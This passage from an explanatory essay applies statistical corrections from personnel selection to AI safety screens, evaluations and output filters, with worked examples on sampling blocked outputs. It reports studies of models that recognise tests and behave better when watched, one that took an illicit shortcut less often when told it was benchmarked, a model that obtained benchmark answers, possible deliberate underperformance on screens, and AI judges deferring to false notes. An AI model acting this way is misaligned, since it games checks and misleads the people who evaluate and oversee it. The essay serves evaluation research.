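In the first row, the correction turns an error of 0.05 into one of 0.13 in the other direction. In the third row, it removes nearly all of an error of 0.13.

Sackett and colleagues recommended leaving concurrent results uncorrected unless there was good evidence about the spread among applicants. Their estimates were much lower than those in an influential 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter, although some of the difference comes from newer data.

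| Hiring method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Work samples | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same planned questions, moved ahead of cognitive ability tests, with which they had been tied.

In 2023, Oh, Le and Roth objected that range restriction in concurrent studies isn't reliably small. People who already have a job have usually passed several hurdles, which together may measure much the same thing as the test. If so, the third row of the example is more realistic than the first, and leaving the result uncorrected makes a useful test look weak. Sackett and colleagues replied that knowing restriction could be substantial isn't enough to determine how large a correction to make.

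Interviews show why borrowing a K from other studies is risky. Some studies interviewed everyone who applied, while others interviewed only people who had already passed a test or an application review. That earlier screening may have narrowed the spread of scores among the interviewees. A K calculated from them would not account for this narrowing, and it would describe a different population from a K calculated in a study that interviewed every applicant.

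Sackett and colleagues have the better argument about the average K, because there is no reason to expect a figure from one design to fit another. Their default is harder to defend, because it is cautious only if underestimating a test does less harm than overestimating it, and wrongly dropping a useful safety evaluation could have serious consequences for a developer. A developer that has kept its screen's scores for rejected cases can calculate its own K and avoid the dispute.

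### Correcting AI measurements for unreliable scores

Spearman's correction for measurement error has a similar weakness, since it depends on a reliability figure that may come from the wrong cases. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) provides data for checking the correction. Zhang studied which steps affected whether AI agents succeeded at household tasks in a text-based simulation. To measure a step's effect, Zhang returned the simulation to the moment before the step and had the agent continue many times, sometimes after the original action and sometimes after one of four alternatives. The effect is the difference in success rate.

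Zhang measured the effects twice for each of 172 steps, with 16 repeats of every action each time. The two sets of results correlated at 0.736, which estimates their reliability. Zhang also compared the second set with smaller parts of the first. Because both sets measure the same effects, any correlation below 1 is due to measurement error, and an accurate correction should raise it to 1.

| Repeats used from the first set | Correlation expected from the 0.736 | Actual correlation | After Spearman's correction |
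|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

The correction works well with eight repeats but falls short with one. The shortfall could be due to chance, because the estimated reliability of 0.736 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 0.84. If the true reliability were 0.55, the expected correlation with one repeat would be 0.20, slightly below the actual 0.24. Correcting such noisy measurements accurately therefore requires an accurate estimate of their noise.

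That estimate also depends on the measure of agreement. When Zhang compared how the two full sets ranked the steps, instead of the sizes of the effects, the correlation was only 0.33. If another score correlated at 0.20 with these results, Spearman's correction would raise that to 0.23 using a reliability of 0.736, but to 0.35 using 0.33.

Zhang had an AI judge rate the steps in earlier runs and compared its ratings with effects measured from three repeats. The median rank correlation within a run was 0.114, which is better left uncorrected because none of the available reliabilities fits it. Using the reliability of 0.33 would raise it to 0.20, but that reliability describes how steps from 43 different runs rank against one another, and Zhang warns that it doesn't measure reliability within a run. The median correlation within a run between two sets of measured effects was 0.60, but it was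 based on 16 repeats instead of three. Zhang could also calculate it for only 29 of the 43 runs, because in the others at least one set showed no differences between steps.

Developers could adopt the same rule for their own evaluations and correct for unreliability only when two conditions are met. The reliability would have to be estimated on the same kind of cases, with the same measure of agreement and the same number of repeats, and its confidence interval would have to stay well above zero. The second condition would guard against the impossible correlations above 1 that *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* obtained from its least reliable data.

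## Which assumptions fail for AI models and their outputs?

The Army's pilot experiment had recorded scores, many separate cases and a known outcome, but AI evaluations rarely have all three. The corrections from personnel selection depend on seven assumptions, and model outputs come much closer to meeting them than models do.

### The screen's scores are on record

Corrections for range restriction need the spread of scores among all cases, including the rejected ones.

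For outputs, a developer can easily calculate the standard deviation of scores before filtering, without storing the rejected messages. This takes three running totals: the number of messages, the sum of their scores and the sum of their squared scores. The assumption that this standard deviation is known fails if the system keeps only a verdict on each message and not its score.

Usually only the developer has a model's scores. Evidence from real use is just as hard for outsiders to get, because user conversations are private, as OpenAI acknowledges. Researchers who test models in stages can help by publishing results for the models they drop. Biskupski and Kleber (2026) did this in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, where they looked for models that could judge other models' answers. They began with 37 chat models, kept the 30 that could reliably give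 a verdict in the right format, and chose 12 of those for full reliability tests. Their appendix includes results from the early stages.

An outsider without such data has to guess the unfiltered spread, and the resulting correlation can be too low or too high. Suppose two evaluations correlate at 0.51 among the models a developer released and at 0.70 among all its models. If the outsider assumes that the released models are the whole population, the estimate stays at 0.51. If the outsider instead uses the spread of a public leaderboard full of small, old models, and that spread is twice the true one, the corrected correlation is 0.89. Reporting the slope and the typical error in points is safer, since neither requires the unfiltered spread.

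### The relationship is a straight line with even scatter

The formulas extend a straight line from the admitted cases to the rejected ones. Percentage scores can't follow a straight line past 0 or 100, and many safety scores are already close to 100. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 77 models' responses to 1,000 hostile prompts from the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, and 67 of the models responded safely more than 95% of the time.

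Item response theory, which exam designers use to compare people who got different questions right, can spread such scores out. It gives each model a safety level θ, and each prompt a difficulty *b* and a discrimination *a*, which is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. The probability of a safe response is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

On this scale, the 67 models ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Models with raw scores of 95.7% and 99.9% could be almost five units apart.

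For prompts with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, a model's score rises from 73% to 95% as θ goes from 1 to 3, but only from 95% to 99.3% as θ goes from 3 to 5. If harm in use falls steadily as θ rises, each percentage point above 95% corresponds to about five times as large a reduction in harm as a point between 73% and 95%. A developer whose screen passes only models above 95% would measure this steeper relationship between score and harm, extend it to the rejected models, and get a corrected correlation that is too high.

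If the later evaluation is the one near its ceiling, the line flattens at the top and the correction is too small, as in Dunbar's simulation. A floor in the later evaluation makes the correction too large. For example, if a cyberattack test is so hard that every rejected model would have scored zero, the formula still extends the downward trend to those models.

Replacing percentages with θ removes much of the curve, but it can't add information that the responses lack. Scores of 99.7% and 99.9% on 1,000 prompts differ by two responses, which could easily be chance. A developer can also choose a harder screen. No model scored above 95% on three of the six benchmarks that Spagliardi and colleagues studied.

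A developer with thousands of reviewed messages can plot them to look for a curve, as Dunbar and Linn recommend, but a dozen models are too few to show a curve.

### Only recorded scores decide admission

An automatic filter that blocks every message above a fixed score meets this assumption exactly. The assumption fails if reviewers also choose messages because a user complained or the topic is in the news.

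Decisions about models almost always involve judgement. Biskupski and Kleber had written cut-offs for accuracy, with a lower one for small models because they are cheaper to run. But they also excluded three OpenAI models because content filters blocked some of the test material, and counted very long running times against several others. They adjusted their software for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had trouble with the required format, because they didn't want to lose a leading model so early. These were sensible decisions, and because they disclosed them, readers can consider whether the slow or filtered models would have been better or worse judges than the rest. Companies rarely explain a release decision in that much detail.

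If staff choose models partly on unrecorded judgement, and that judgement helps predict harm, the correction for pre-filtering will usually be too small. Suppose staff send half of their models to experts, giving equal weight to a recorded risk score and their own hunches. The score correlates with harm at 0.50 and the hunches at 0.40, and the two are unrelated to each other. Among the models the experts see, the score's correlation with harm is 0.30. Thorndike's Case II formula, which assumes that staff selected on the score alone, raises this only to 0.36, still below the true 0.50. The low-scoring models in this sample are mostly ones that someone had a strong hunch about, so they are more dangerous on average than low-scoring models in general.

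Reasons for admission that are unrelated to harm cause no bias. Heckman's method uses them, but it needs far more models than most developers have. An easier remedy is for staff to write down a rating of each model before they decide whether to admit it. A correction can then include their hunches as another recorded score.

### The cases are many and independent

Suppose 12 models are the top 10% on a screen, and their screen scores correlate with a later evaluation at 0.37. Case II gives a corrected correlation of 0.70. But with only 12 models, the 95% interval around the uncorrected figure runs from about −0.25 to 0.78, and correcting both ends widens it to −0.54 to 0.95. The later evaluation might largely repeat the screen, or the models that do well on one might do badly on the other.

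Even this interval assumes that the models are independent. If the 12 admitted models are a tenth of those screened, the developer screened 120, and could hardly reach that number without counting sizes, checkpoints and fine-tuned versions of the same model. Biskupski and Kleber's 37 models included five sizes of Qwen2.5 and four of DeepSeek-R1. Models in one family tend to share training data and methods, and therefore faults. If the 12 admitted models carried only as much information as five independent ones, the corrected interval would run from about −0.94 to 0.99, which is almost every possible value.

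Outputs are plentiful but not fully independent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) collected 9,000 responses from each of several models at one setting, but used only 90 prompts. Such a sample is much more informative about those prompts than about others. Broadwater also warns that server conditions may make repeated responses correlated, in which case the usual margins of error would be too narrow.

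The same problem affects real traffic. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 messages, 20 from each of 500 users, and the harmfulness of messages from the same user correlates at 0.2. For estimating how common harm is, those messages provide about as much information as 2,100 independent ones, and the true margin of error is more than twice what a calculation assuming independence gives. Ignoring the correlation makes the estimate look too precise but doesn't bias it. The developer can get a realistic margin by resampling whole users or whole prompts instead of single messages.

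### The screen selects cases without changing them

Developers usually try to fix a model that fails an evaluation, whereas failing a written exam didn't change how well a pilot candidate could fly. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused the model's internal use, turned the failures into new evaluations and worked on its alignment. OpenAI says that improving on those evaluations also led to safer behaviour in real use.

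Retraining a model that fails the screen is a good way to make it safer, but corrections for range restriction assume that low scorers are missing from the sample. Here the low scorer returns with a better score. If retraining removed the bad behaviour everywhere, the developer can treat the new version as a new case, though one closely related to the old. If it removed the behaviour only on the screen's own questions, the new score is too high, and the screen predicts the later evaluation less well for retrained models than for models that passed the first time. No formula based on the spread of scores can tell these two groups apart. Developers can do so only if they keep each version's scores and a record of what they trained it on.

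Repeated attempts cause a similar problem without any retraining. A model with a 20% chance of passing a noisy screen has a 67% chance of passing at least once in five tries (1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67). Suppose half of a developer's candidates have that 20% chance and the other half are better models with an 80% chance. The weaker models make up 20% of those that pass if each model gets one try, and 40% if each gets five. If the developer records only the passing score, the weaker models look as good as the better ones. Recording every attempt solves this, because the average of five scores is a better measure than any one of them.

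Users can also rephrase a harmful request until a response gets past an output filter. If the filter stops 80% of these responses, a user who tries five phrasings still has a 67% chance of getting at least one through, provided the attempts are independent.

### Prompts that pass once and fail later

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can pass a screen on one run and fail it on another. Several studies have measured how often this happens. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, gave two small models 5,694 prompts and collected five responses to each prompt, then 150 more to each in a separate run.

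| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with no unsafe response in 5 | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, prompts with at least one unsafe response in 150 | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |
| Unsafe share of all responses, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe share of all responses, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |

The short test measured the overall rate of unsafe responses almost perfectly but was a poor guide to individual prompts. We should expect this because a prompt that draws an unsafe response 1% of the time has a 95% chance of passing five trials and a 78% chance of failing at least once in 150.

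Some of these failures may be mistakes by the AI model that judged the responses, which agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample of 200. If the judge wrongly flagged just one safe response in a thousand, 14% of safe prompts would appear to fail within 150 trials. Its rate of false flags on Gemma's responses must have been lower than one in a thousand, since only 3.8% of those prompts failed. When Broadwater and Broadwater used the short test's results to predict which of the passing prompts were riskiest, 40.8% of the tenth predicted to be riskiest for Qwen went on to fail. This suggests many of the failures were real, unless the judge's mistakes clustered on the same topics.

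Suppose a developer screens each prompt with five responses, runs an expensive test on the prompts that pass, and finds failures in 16% of them. That result alone wouldn't show that the expensive test detects something the screen can't, because Broadwater and Broadwater found failures at that rate by running their original test for longer.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four models on 876 harmful prompts, using 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts changed label at least once between refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single test matched the verdict from many samples 92.5% of the time. Requests for copyrighted material caused much of the instability, while none of the 15 prompts about self-harm was unstable. A developer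 could therefore save money by repeating tests mainly on topics where the boundary of acceptable behaviour is unclear.

In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), four models produced no failures in three samples for 81.7% of model-prompt combinations. Many of those prompts failed occasionally when Broadwater sampled them more often, and for most prompts the estimated failure rate settled only after 20 to 50 samples. Broadwater concludes that short tests systematically understate risk. This is true if risk means whether a prompt can ever fail, but the table above shows that short tests don't necessarily understate the average failure rate.

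The stress-testing study of 90 prompts seems to contradict this. Gemma 3n E4B and GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.978 and 0.989 on a test with three responses per prompt, yet failed 19.5% and 7.8% of the time over 100 responses per prompt. Part of the gap comes from scoring, because the short test gave half marks for evading a harmful request without refusing, while the long test counted this as a failure. But even under the short test's scoring, the long test's results come to only about 0.88 and 0.92. Taking more samples doesn't change the expected average, so something else must have differed between the tests. This makes the comparison weaker evidence for the value of repeated sampling than the larger study.

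### Cases behave in tests as they do in use

A correction can estimate how a rejected model would have done on the later evaluation, but the model might behave differently with real users. Many models can distinguish tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave records of 413 tests and 333 real uses to 12 models and asked which were tests. Given one record of each kind, the models would pick out the test between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each company's family of models, the newest did best. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted, or change its behaviour when it does.

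*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 took an illicit shortcut in 34% of runs of one task, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. If Fable 5.2 recognises a safety test, the results could therefore make it look better than it is.

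But *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real situations. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation had no significant effect. Telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly had the largest gaps between evaluations and real situations, so some poor results may come from misunderstanding the test.

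Recognizing a test can distort a model's capability scores too. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model identified the benchmark it was taking and obtained the answers, so its score in those cases did not measure how well it could research a question.

Developers can count how often models mention being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares such statements in tests and in real use, but cautions that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. Anthropic has also looked inside its models for signs of awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of its audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2, but did not estimate whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or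 by how much. Evaluators need both estimates to adjust the results.

Filtering worsens the problem of models recognising evaluations. Suppose that 20 of a developer's 100 models would misbehave in use, and that 10 of these 20 recognise the screen and behave well during it. The screen rejects the other 10. If models can recognise the later evaluation by the same cues, it will catch none of the 10 bad models that remain. If both evaluations had run on all 100 models, they would have agreed perfectly while missing the same 10 bad models. A correction for filtering could recover that perfect agreement, but the agreement would not show how the models that passed the screen would behave in use.

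Making tests more realistic helps, but the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) argues that models may inevitably recognise some tests, because many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably aren't doing yet. A model that suddenly receives such a task has good reason to suspect a test. Retraining can also make test results harder to interpret. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses training that reduced models' covert behaviour in tests but also made them more aware of their situation, so some of the apparent improvement may have come from recognising the tests.

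The assumption is safest for outputs from real use, because reviewers who read a message weeks later can't change how the model behaved when it wrote it. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation aims to extend some of this advantage to unreleased models, according to *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*. For ordinary tests, a correction can still estimate how well two evaluations agree, but their agreement doesn't show that either matches real behaviour.

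### There is an outcome to predict

The Army could check its tests against whether trainees graduated, but there is no equivalent record for the worst outcomes that AI evaluations are meant to prevent, such as a mass-casualty attack. If no model has caused a catastrophe, the outcome is the same for every model, so there is no correlation between evaluation results and outcomes to correct.

Companies have to use judgement instead. In its assessment of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". It raised the rating because disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. The change may well be reasonable, but neither rating can serve as a criterion, because nobody observed the harm they describe.

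Researchers therefore use proxies, such as experts' ratings or results from a more realistic test. A proxy can agree with the screen for reasons unrelated to harm, most simply because the two share questions. If two tests of 100 equally variable questions have 30 in common and are otherwise unrelated, their scores will correlate at 0.30. A correction for range restriction would preserve this false agreement along with any real agreement. OpenAI's incident-based evaluations carry a similar risk. If the company improves a model using certain incidents and then tests it on close variants of them, a good result may not extend to new kinds of incidents.

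General capability is a subtler common cause of agreement between evaluations. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) found that a single component explained about 71% of the variance in 26 chat models' scores on capability benchmarks. MT-Bench, which grades conversations and was counted as an alignment benchmark in the paper, had a rank correlation of 0.79 with that component. Two tests that each correlated with capability at 0.79, and had nothing else in common, would correlate with each other at 0.62. The models in the study are now old, but the arithmetic applies to new ones. A developer that reports agreement between two safety evaluations should also report how much agreement remains after controlling for capability.

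This assumption causes less trouble for outputs. Experts can read a message and decide whether it contains working instructions for a weapon, and for many kinds of misbehaviour, such as deleting a user's files, the harm is visible in the record. A developer can treat these verdicts as a criterion for what the model produced, but not for whether anyone would have acted on a dangerous message or how much harm would have followed.

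### Which corrections carry over?

The table applies these assumptions to the corrections described earlier. "Rarely" means that a method could work in principle, but few developers have enough independent models or complete enough records of their decisions.

| Correction | Outputs | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Case II | Yes, with a fixed cut-off and logged scores | Rarely |
| Case III and Lawley's matrices | Yes, if the logs include every score that affected admission | Rarely |
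| Maximum likelihood and multiple imputation | Yes, under the same condition | Rarely |
| Imputation with logistic regression | Only if the screen sends on a large share of outputs | No, because there are too few verdicts of each kind |
| Begg–Greenes | Yes, if reviewers read a random sample of unflagged outputs | Rarely, and only if the developer also tests some rejected models |
| Spearman's correction | Yes, if judges rate the same outputs more than once | Partly: rerunning a test reveals its random error, but reliability across models requires many models |
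| Case IV | No, because whatever else decides admission is likely to have its own link to harm | No, for the same reason |
| Case V type | Seldom useful: a developer that has both spreads usually has both sets of scores and can calculate the correlation directly | Only for outsiders, if the developer publishes both spreads |
| Heckman's two steps | Only if something unrelated to harm, such as reviewers' workload, affects which outputs they read | No, because there are too few models |
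| Any correction meant to show how well a test predicts catastrophe | No | No |

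## How can stages be tested so that little correction is needed?

Running the later evaluation on some of the cases the screen would reject makes most corrections unnecessary. The Army's pilot experiment did this with people, at great cost. AI developers can often do it cheaply, because they can copy a model, store a blocked output and rerun a test.

### Run both evaluations on the same unfiltered cases

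The simplest design is to run both evaluations on every output in an unscreened development set. The developer can then measure agreement, overlap and added value directly, and can apply any cut-off afterwards to see how much filtering would have distorted each figure.

Erez and colleagues compared Garak's evaluators with a language model in this way. A scan cost about $15, and having the language model judge every attack category added $5.25. Replacing only the few evaluators with the largest expected gains cost $0.15 and raised accuracy from 72% to 81.9%. The researchers used a separate model as a verifier, and one of them labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with it on 93% of them. The verifier skipped three categories where Garak's evaluators and the language model agreed. Checking a random sample from those categories would have shown whether the shared judgments were accurate.

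Their verifier did not see the other evaluators' verdicts. This precaution is essential because AI judges tend to defer to an earlier verdict. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four AI judges the tools to check whether an agent had completed its task, then added a false note that a domain expert had already reviewed the work. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts a judge had got right without it. In about 70% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, reached the correct conclusion and then deferred to the note.

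Suppose a screen misjudges 100 outputs, and a judge that isn't shown the screen's verdicts would detect 90 of those mistakes. If showing the judge those verdicts reversed 40% of its correct judgements, it would detect only 54, and the screen would look much more accurate than it is. The effect may be smaller in practice. In a related test by Brown and colleagues, notes attributed to an earlier AI judge had less influence than notes attributed to an expert, though their influence was still substantial.

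Telling the judge to ignore the earlier result does not work reliably. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) showed eight models a randomly chosen low "prior score". Seven gave lower scores as a result, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's acceptance rate fell by 22 percentage points. In follow-up tests, neither a warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the overall shift in scores. *Who Makes the Decision?* (2026), an audit of a system that monitors cryptocurrency transactions, cites similar failures as the reason for changing the system's structure instead of its prompt.

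The developer should therefore remove the screen's verdict from everything the second judge receives. It should also mix flagged and unflagged outputs, because a judge who receives only flagged outputs still knows the verdict.

The main limit of an unfiltered set is that it contains few examples of rare harms. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, calculate that a behaviour must occur in about three of every 100,000 responses to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000.

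### Test checkpoints that failed the screen

When the cases are models, the developer can run the later evaluation on saved checkpoints that the screen rejected. Even a few help, because they widen the range of screen scores. If scores are normally distributed and the relationship is linear, testing six models drawn at random from the whole range would measure how the later score changes with the screen score about as precisely as testing 16 or 17 drawn from the top half.

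The developer should choose the rejected checkpoints at random or by a rule written beforehand, because picking the ones that worry staff would make rejected models look more dangerous than they are. The developer also needs to save each checkpoint before retraining it.

A rejected model has no record of behaviour in public use, but OpenAI's Deployment Simulation could provide a substitute. The method takes recorded conversations and has the new model write the next reply, which no user receives. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, the method's forecasts for released models were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates OpenAI later observed. OpenAI could also run the simulation on a model it never releases, although nobody could then check the forecast.

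### Report results before and after mitigations

Because safeguards also filter what a tester sees, the developer should test the model both with and without them.

Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, proposed this as a general rule in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines a pre-mitigation model as one that refuses no requests. Such a version may not exist if the developer trained the model to be useful and to refuse at the same time, in which case the developer has to make a "helpful-only" version for testing. The post-mitigation model has refusal training, filters or both. The table summarises the researchers' conclusions from each combination of results.

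| | Finished product refuses dangerous requests | Finished product often complies |
|---|---|---|
| Model lacks dangerous capabilities | Probably safe to release, even with its weights public | May be safe now, but stronger successors need better safeguards |
| Model has dangerous capabilities | May be safe behind a controlled interface if the weights are secure | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

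They illustrated the idea with four models that are now old. They had no access to pre-mitigation versions, so they estimated knowledge from multiple-choice chemistry questions mild enough to avoid refusals. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% correctly. But on 39 open-ended dangerous questions, GPT-4o complied about half the time and o1 only 10–15% of the time. Neither test alone would have shown that the two models had similar knowledge but different safeguards.

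The sample was too small for finer distinctions. Bowen and colleagues' summary of the work, *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), uses 20% compliance as an illustrative limit. If a model complied with 5 of the 39 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its compliance rate would be about 4% to 27%, so the true rate could be on either side of that limit.

### Draw a random sample of what the screen blocks

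A random bypass sample takes few resources per output, but the developer has to keep drawing it for as long as the screen is in use. Suppose a screen blocks 20,000 of 1,000,000 outputs. The developer draws 500 of the blocked outputs at random and runs the later evaluation on them offline, so that no user receives them. Each represents 20,000 / 500 = 40 blocked outputs. If 400 of the 500 are harmful, then about 400 × 40 = 16,000 of the blocked outputs were harmful and about 4,000 were false alarms.

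The standard error of that estimate is

20,000 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 360

so the 95% confidence interval is about 15,300 to 16,700. Some screens block so little that sampling is unnecessary. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes an Anthropic system that refuses 0.05% of production traffic. At that rate, a million outputs would include only about 500 blocked ones, and the developer could test them all.

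Counting each tested output 40 times is an example of *inverse-probability weighting*. Each blocked output had a 1-in-40 chance of being drawn, and its weight is the inverse of that chance. In general,

estimated number of harmful outputs = sum of yᵢ / πᵢ over all tested outputs

where yᵢ is 1 if output i is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and πᵢ is the probability that the developer would draw it. An output that was certain to be tested counts once. The same weights can be used to calculate averages, standard deviations and correlations for the unfiltered population.

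The weights can differ between groups. Suppose the developer also tests 2,000 of the 980,000 outputs that the screen let through, and 4 are harmful. Each represents 490 outputs, so the screen missed about 1,960 harmful ones. It therefore caught 16,000 of about 17,960, or 89%, which is also what the Begg–Greenes correction would give. Because the estimate of misses is based on only four harmful outputs, the true catch rate could be from about 76% to 97%. Doubling the sample of blocked outputs would barely narrow this range, so the developer should spend any extra money on testing more of the outputs that the screen let through.

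Inverse-probability weighting also works with estimated probabilities, which researchers often use when they didn't choose the sample themselves. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) describes estimating each patient's chance of being checked from the test result and other recorded facts. But the estimate can leave out an important factor. In a simulation in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), two variables affected which patients doctors tested for heart disease. Weights based on only one of them did no better than no weights, while weights based on the true probabilities substantially improved the predictions. A developer that draws its own random sample knows the true probabilities because it set them.

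### Sample uncertain and rare cases more heavily

Sampling all blocked outputs at the same rate wastes effort on obvious cases. If 96% of the outputs with very high risk scores are harmful, testing another one usually adds little information. Outputs near the screen's threshold are harder to predict, so each test there reduces uncertainty more.

Suppose 15,000 of the 20,000 blocked outputs scored far above the threshold and 5,000 scored just above it. The developer tests 250 from each group.

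| Risk score | Blocked outputs | Tested | Weight | Harmful among those tested | Estimated harmful in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far above the threshold | 15,000 | 250 | 60 | 240 | 14,400 |
| Just above the threshold | 5,000 | 250 | 20 | 80 | 1,600 |
| Total | 20,000 | 500 | | 320 | 16,000 |

The estimate is still 16,000, but its standard error falls from about 360 to about 240. A simple random sample would need more than 1,100 outputs to be as precise. Without the weights, the developer would report that 320 of 500, or 64%, of blocked outputs were harmful, when the true share is 80%. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from real conversations, avoids this mistake by keeping its random and specially selected messages separate and using only the random ones to describe ordinary traffic.

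Rare classes also need extra sampling, because a random sample may include few or none of them. If 100 of the 20,000 blocked outputs concern biological weapons, a random sample of 500 will contain 2.5 of them on average and has an 8% chance of containing none. The developer can instead test all 100, giving each a weight of 1, and sample from the rest.

Pinterest uses this kind of sampling every day to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that an item's chance of selection rises with its number of views and its risk score. A small constant in the formula gives even low-risk items some chance of selection. In three policy areas, the share of violations in the sample was 6 to 11 times as high when risk scores were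 used as when items were sampled by views alone.

A few cases can get enormous weights. If an output had a 1-in-100,000 chance of selection and turns out to be harmful, it adds 100,000 to the estimate by itself. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, recommend dividing cases into groups, then sampling likely errors more often within each group. On one set of images, this was about nine times as efficient as simple random sampling. On a cancer dataset, it was 1.65 times as efficient, while favouring likely errors without groups did no better than random sampling. On another dataset, however, adding groups made the estimate less precise.

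A sample that concentrates on cases near the threshold also needs enough low-risk cases. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used Jev, the fast model described earlier, to find pregnancies in police crash reports. Its validation sample concentrated on reports with probabilities between 0.30 and 0.95 and included only 25 below 0.30. Even if none of those 25 contained a missed case, the true miss rate in that group could still be as high as 11%. When a screen rejects or passes millions of low-risk outputs, most of the harm could go undetected even at a much lower miss rate.

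People should check the harmful outputs that an AI judge reports in such a group. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000, it will produce about two false finds in the sample of 2,000 outputs that the screen let through. Half of the four finds in the earlier example could then be mistakes. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction for this:

corrected share = (measured share − judge's false-alarm rate) / (judge's sensitivity − judge's false-alarm rate)

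### When nobody can test a rejected case

When the rejected cases are gone, or an outsider can't get access to them, the result should be reported as a range. Suppose an auditor learns that a developer screened 40 checkpoints for dangerous capabilities and sent the 10 highest scorers to experts, who judged 4 of them dangerous. The developer has deleted the other 30.

If the auditor assumes nothing about those 30, the *worst-case bounds* on the number of dangerous checkpoints are 4 and 34. The screen may have caught anywhere between 12% and all of them.

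A weak assumption can narrow the range. The rejected checkpoints scored lower on the capability screen, so the auditor might assume that the share of them that were dangerous was no higher than the 40% experts found among admitted checkpoints. In that case, at most 12 of the 30 rejected checkpoints were dangerous, and the screen caught at least 4 of 16 dangerous checkpoints, or 25%. The assumption could be wrong if some models deliberately did badly on the screen. For an alignment screen, which rejects models that look unsafe, the auditor would instead assume that rejected models were dangerous at least as often as admitted ones.

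Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, used this method early in the pandemic, when about 0.5% of people in Illinois had been tested. Without assumptions about everyone else, the data put almost no limits on how many people could have been infected. By assuming that untested people were infected no more often than tested people, and allowing for false negative tests, they narrowed the infection rate to between 0.1% and 51.7%. That is still very wide, but they argue that a credible range is more informative than a single figure based on assumptions nobody can justify.

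The auditor can also do a *sensitivity analysis*, which shows how the answer changes with the assumption:

| Assumed share of rejected checkpoints that were dangerous | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Share of dangerous checkpoints that the screen caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 10% | 3 | 57% |
| 20% | 6 | 40% |
| 40% | 12 | 25% |
| 100% | 30 | 12% |

The developer's claim that its screen catches at least half of dangerous checkpoints holds only if no more than 4 of the 30 (13%) were dangerous. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, call such a limit a "breakdown" level. They studied a bank's loan applications, where nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Reporting the breakdown level lets readers judge whether 13% is plausible, even if they disagree about the most likely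 value.

The same approach works for correlations. If the auditor knows only that the standard deviation of the screen's scores was 1 to 2 times as large among all models as among admitted ones, the Case II formula turns a correlation of 0.51 into a range of 0.51 to 0.76.

### Cost, danger, confidentiality and outdated tests

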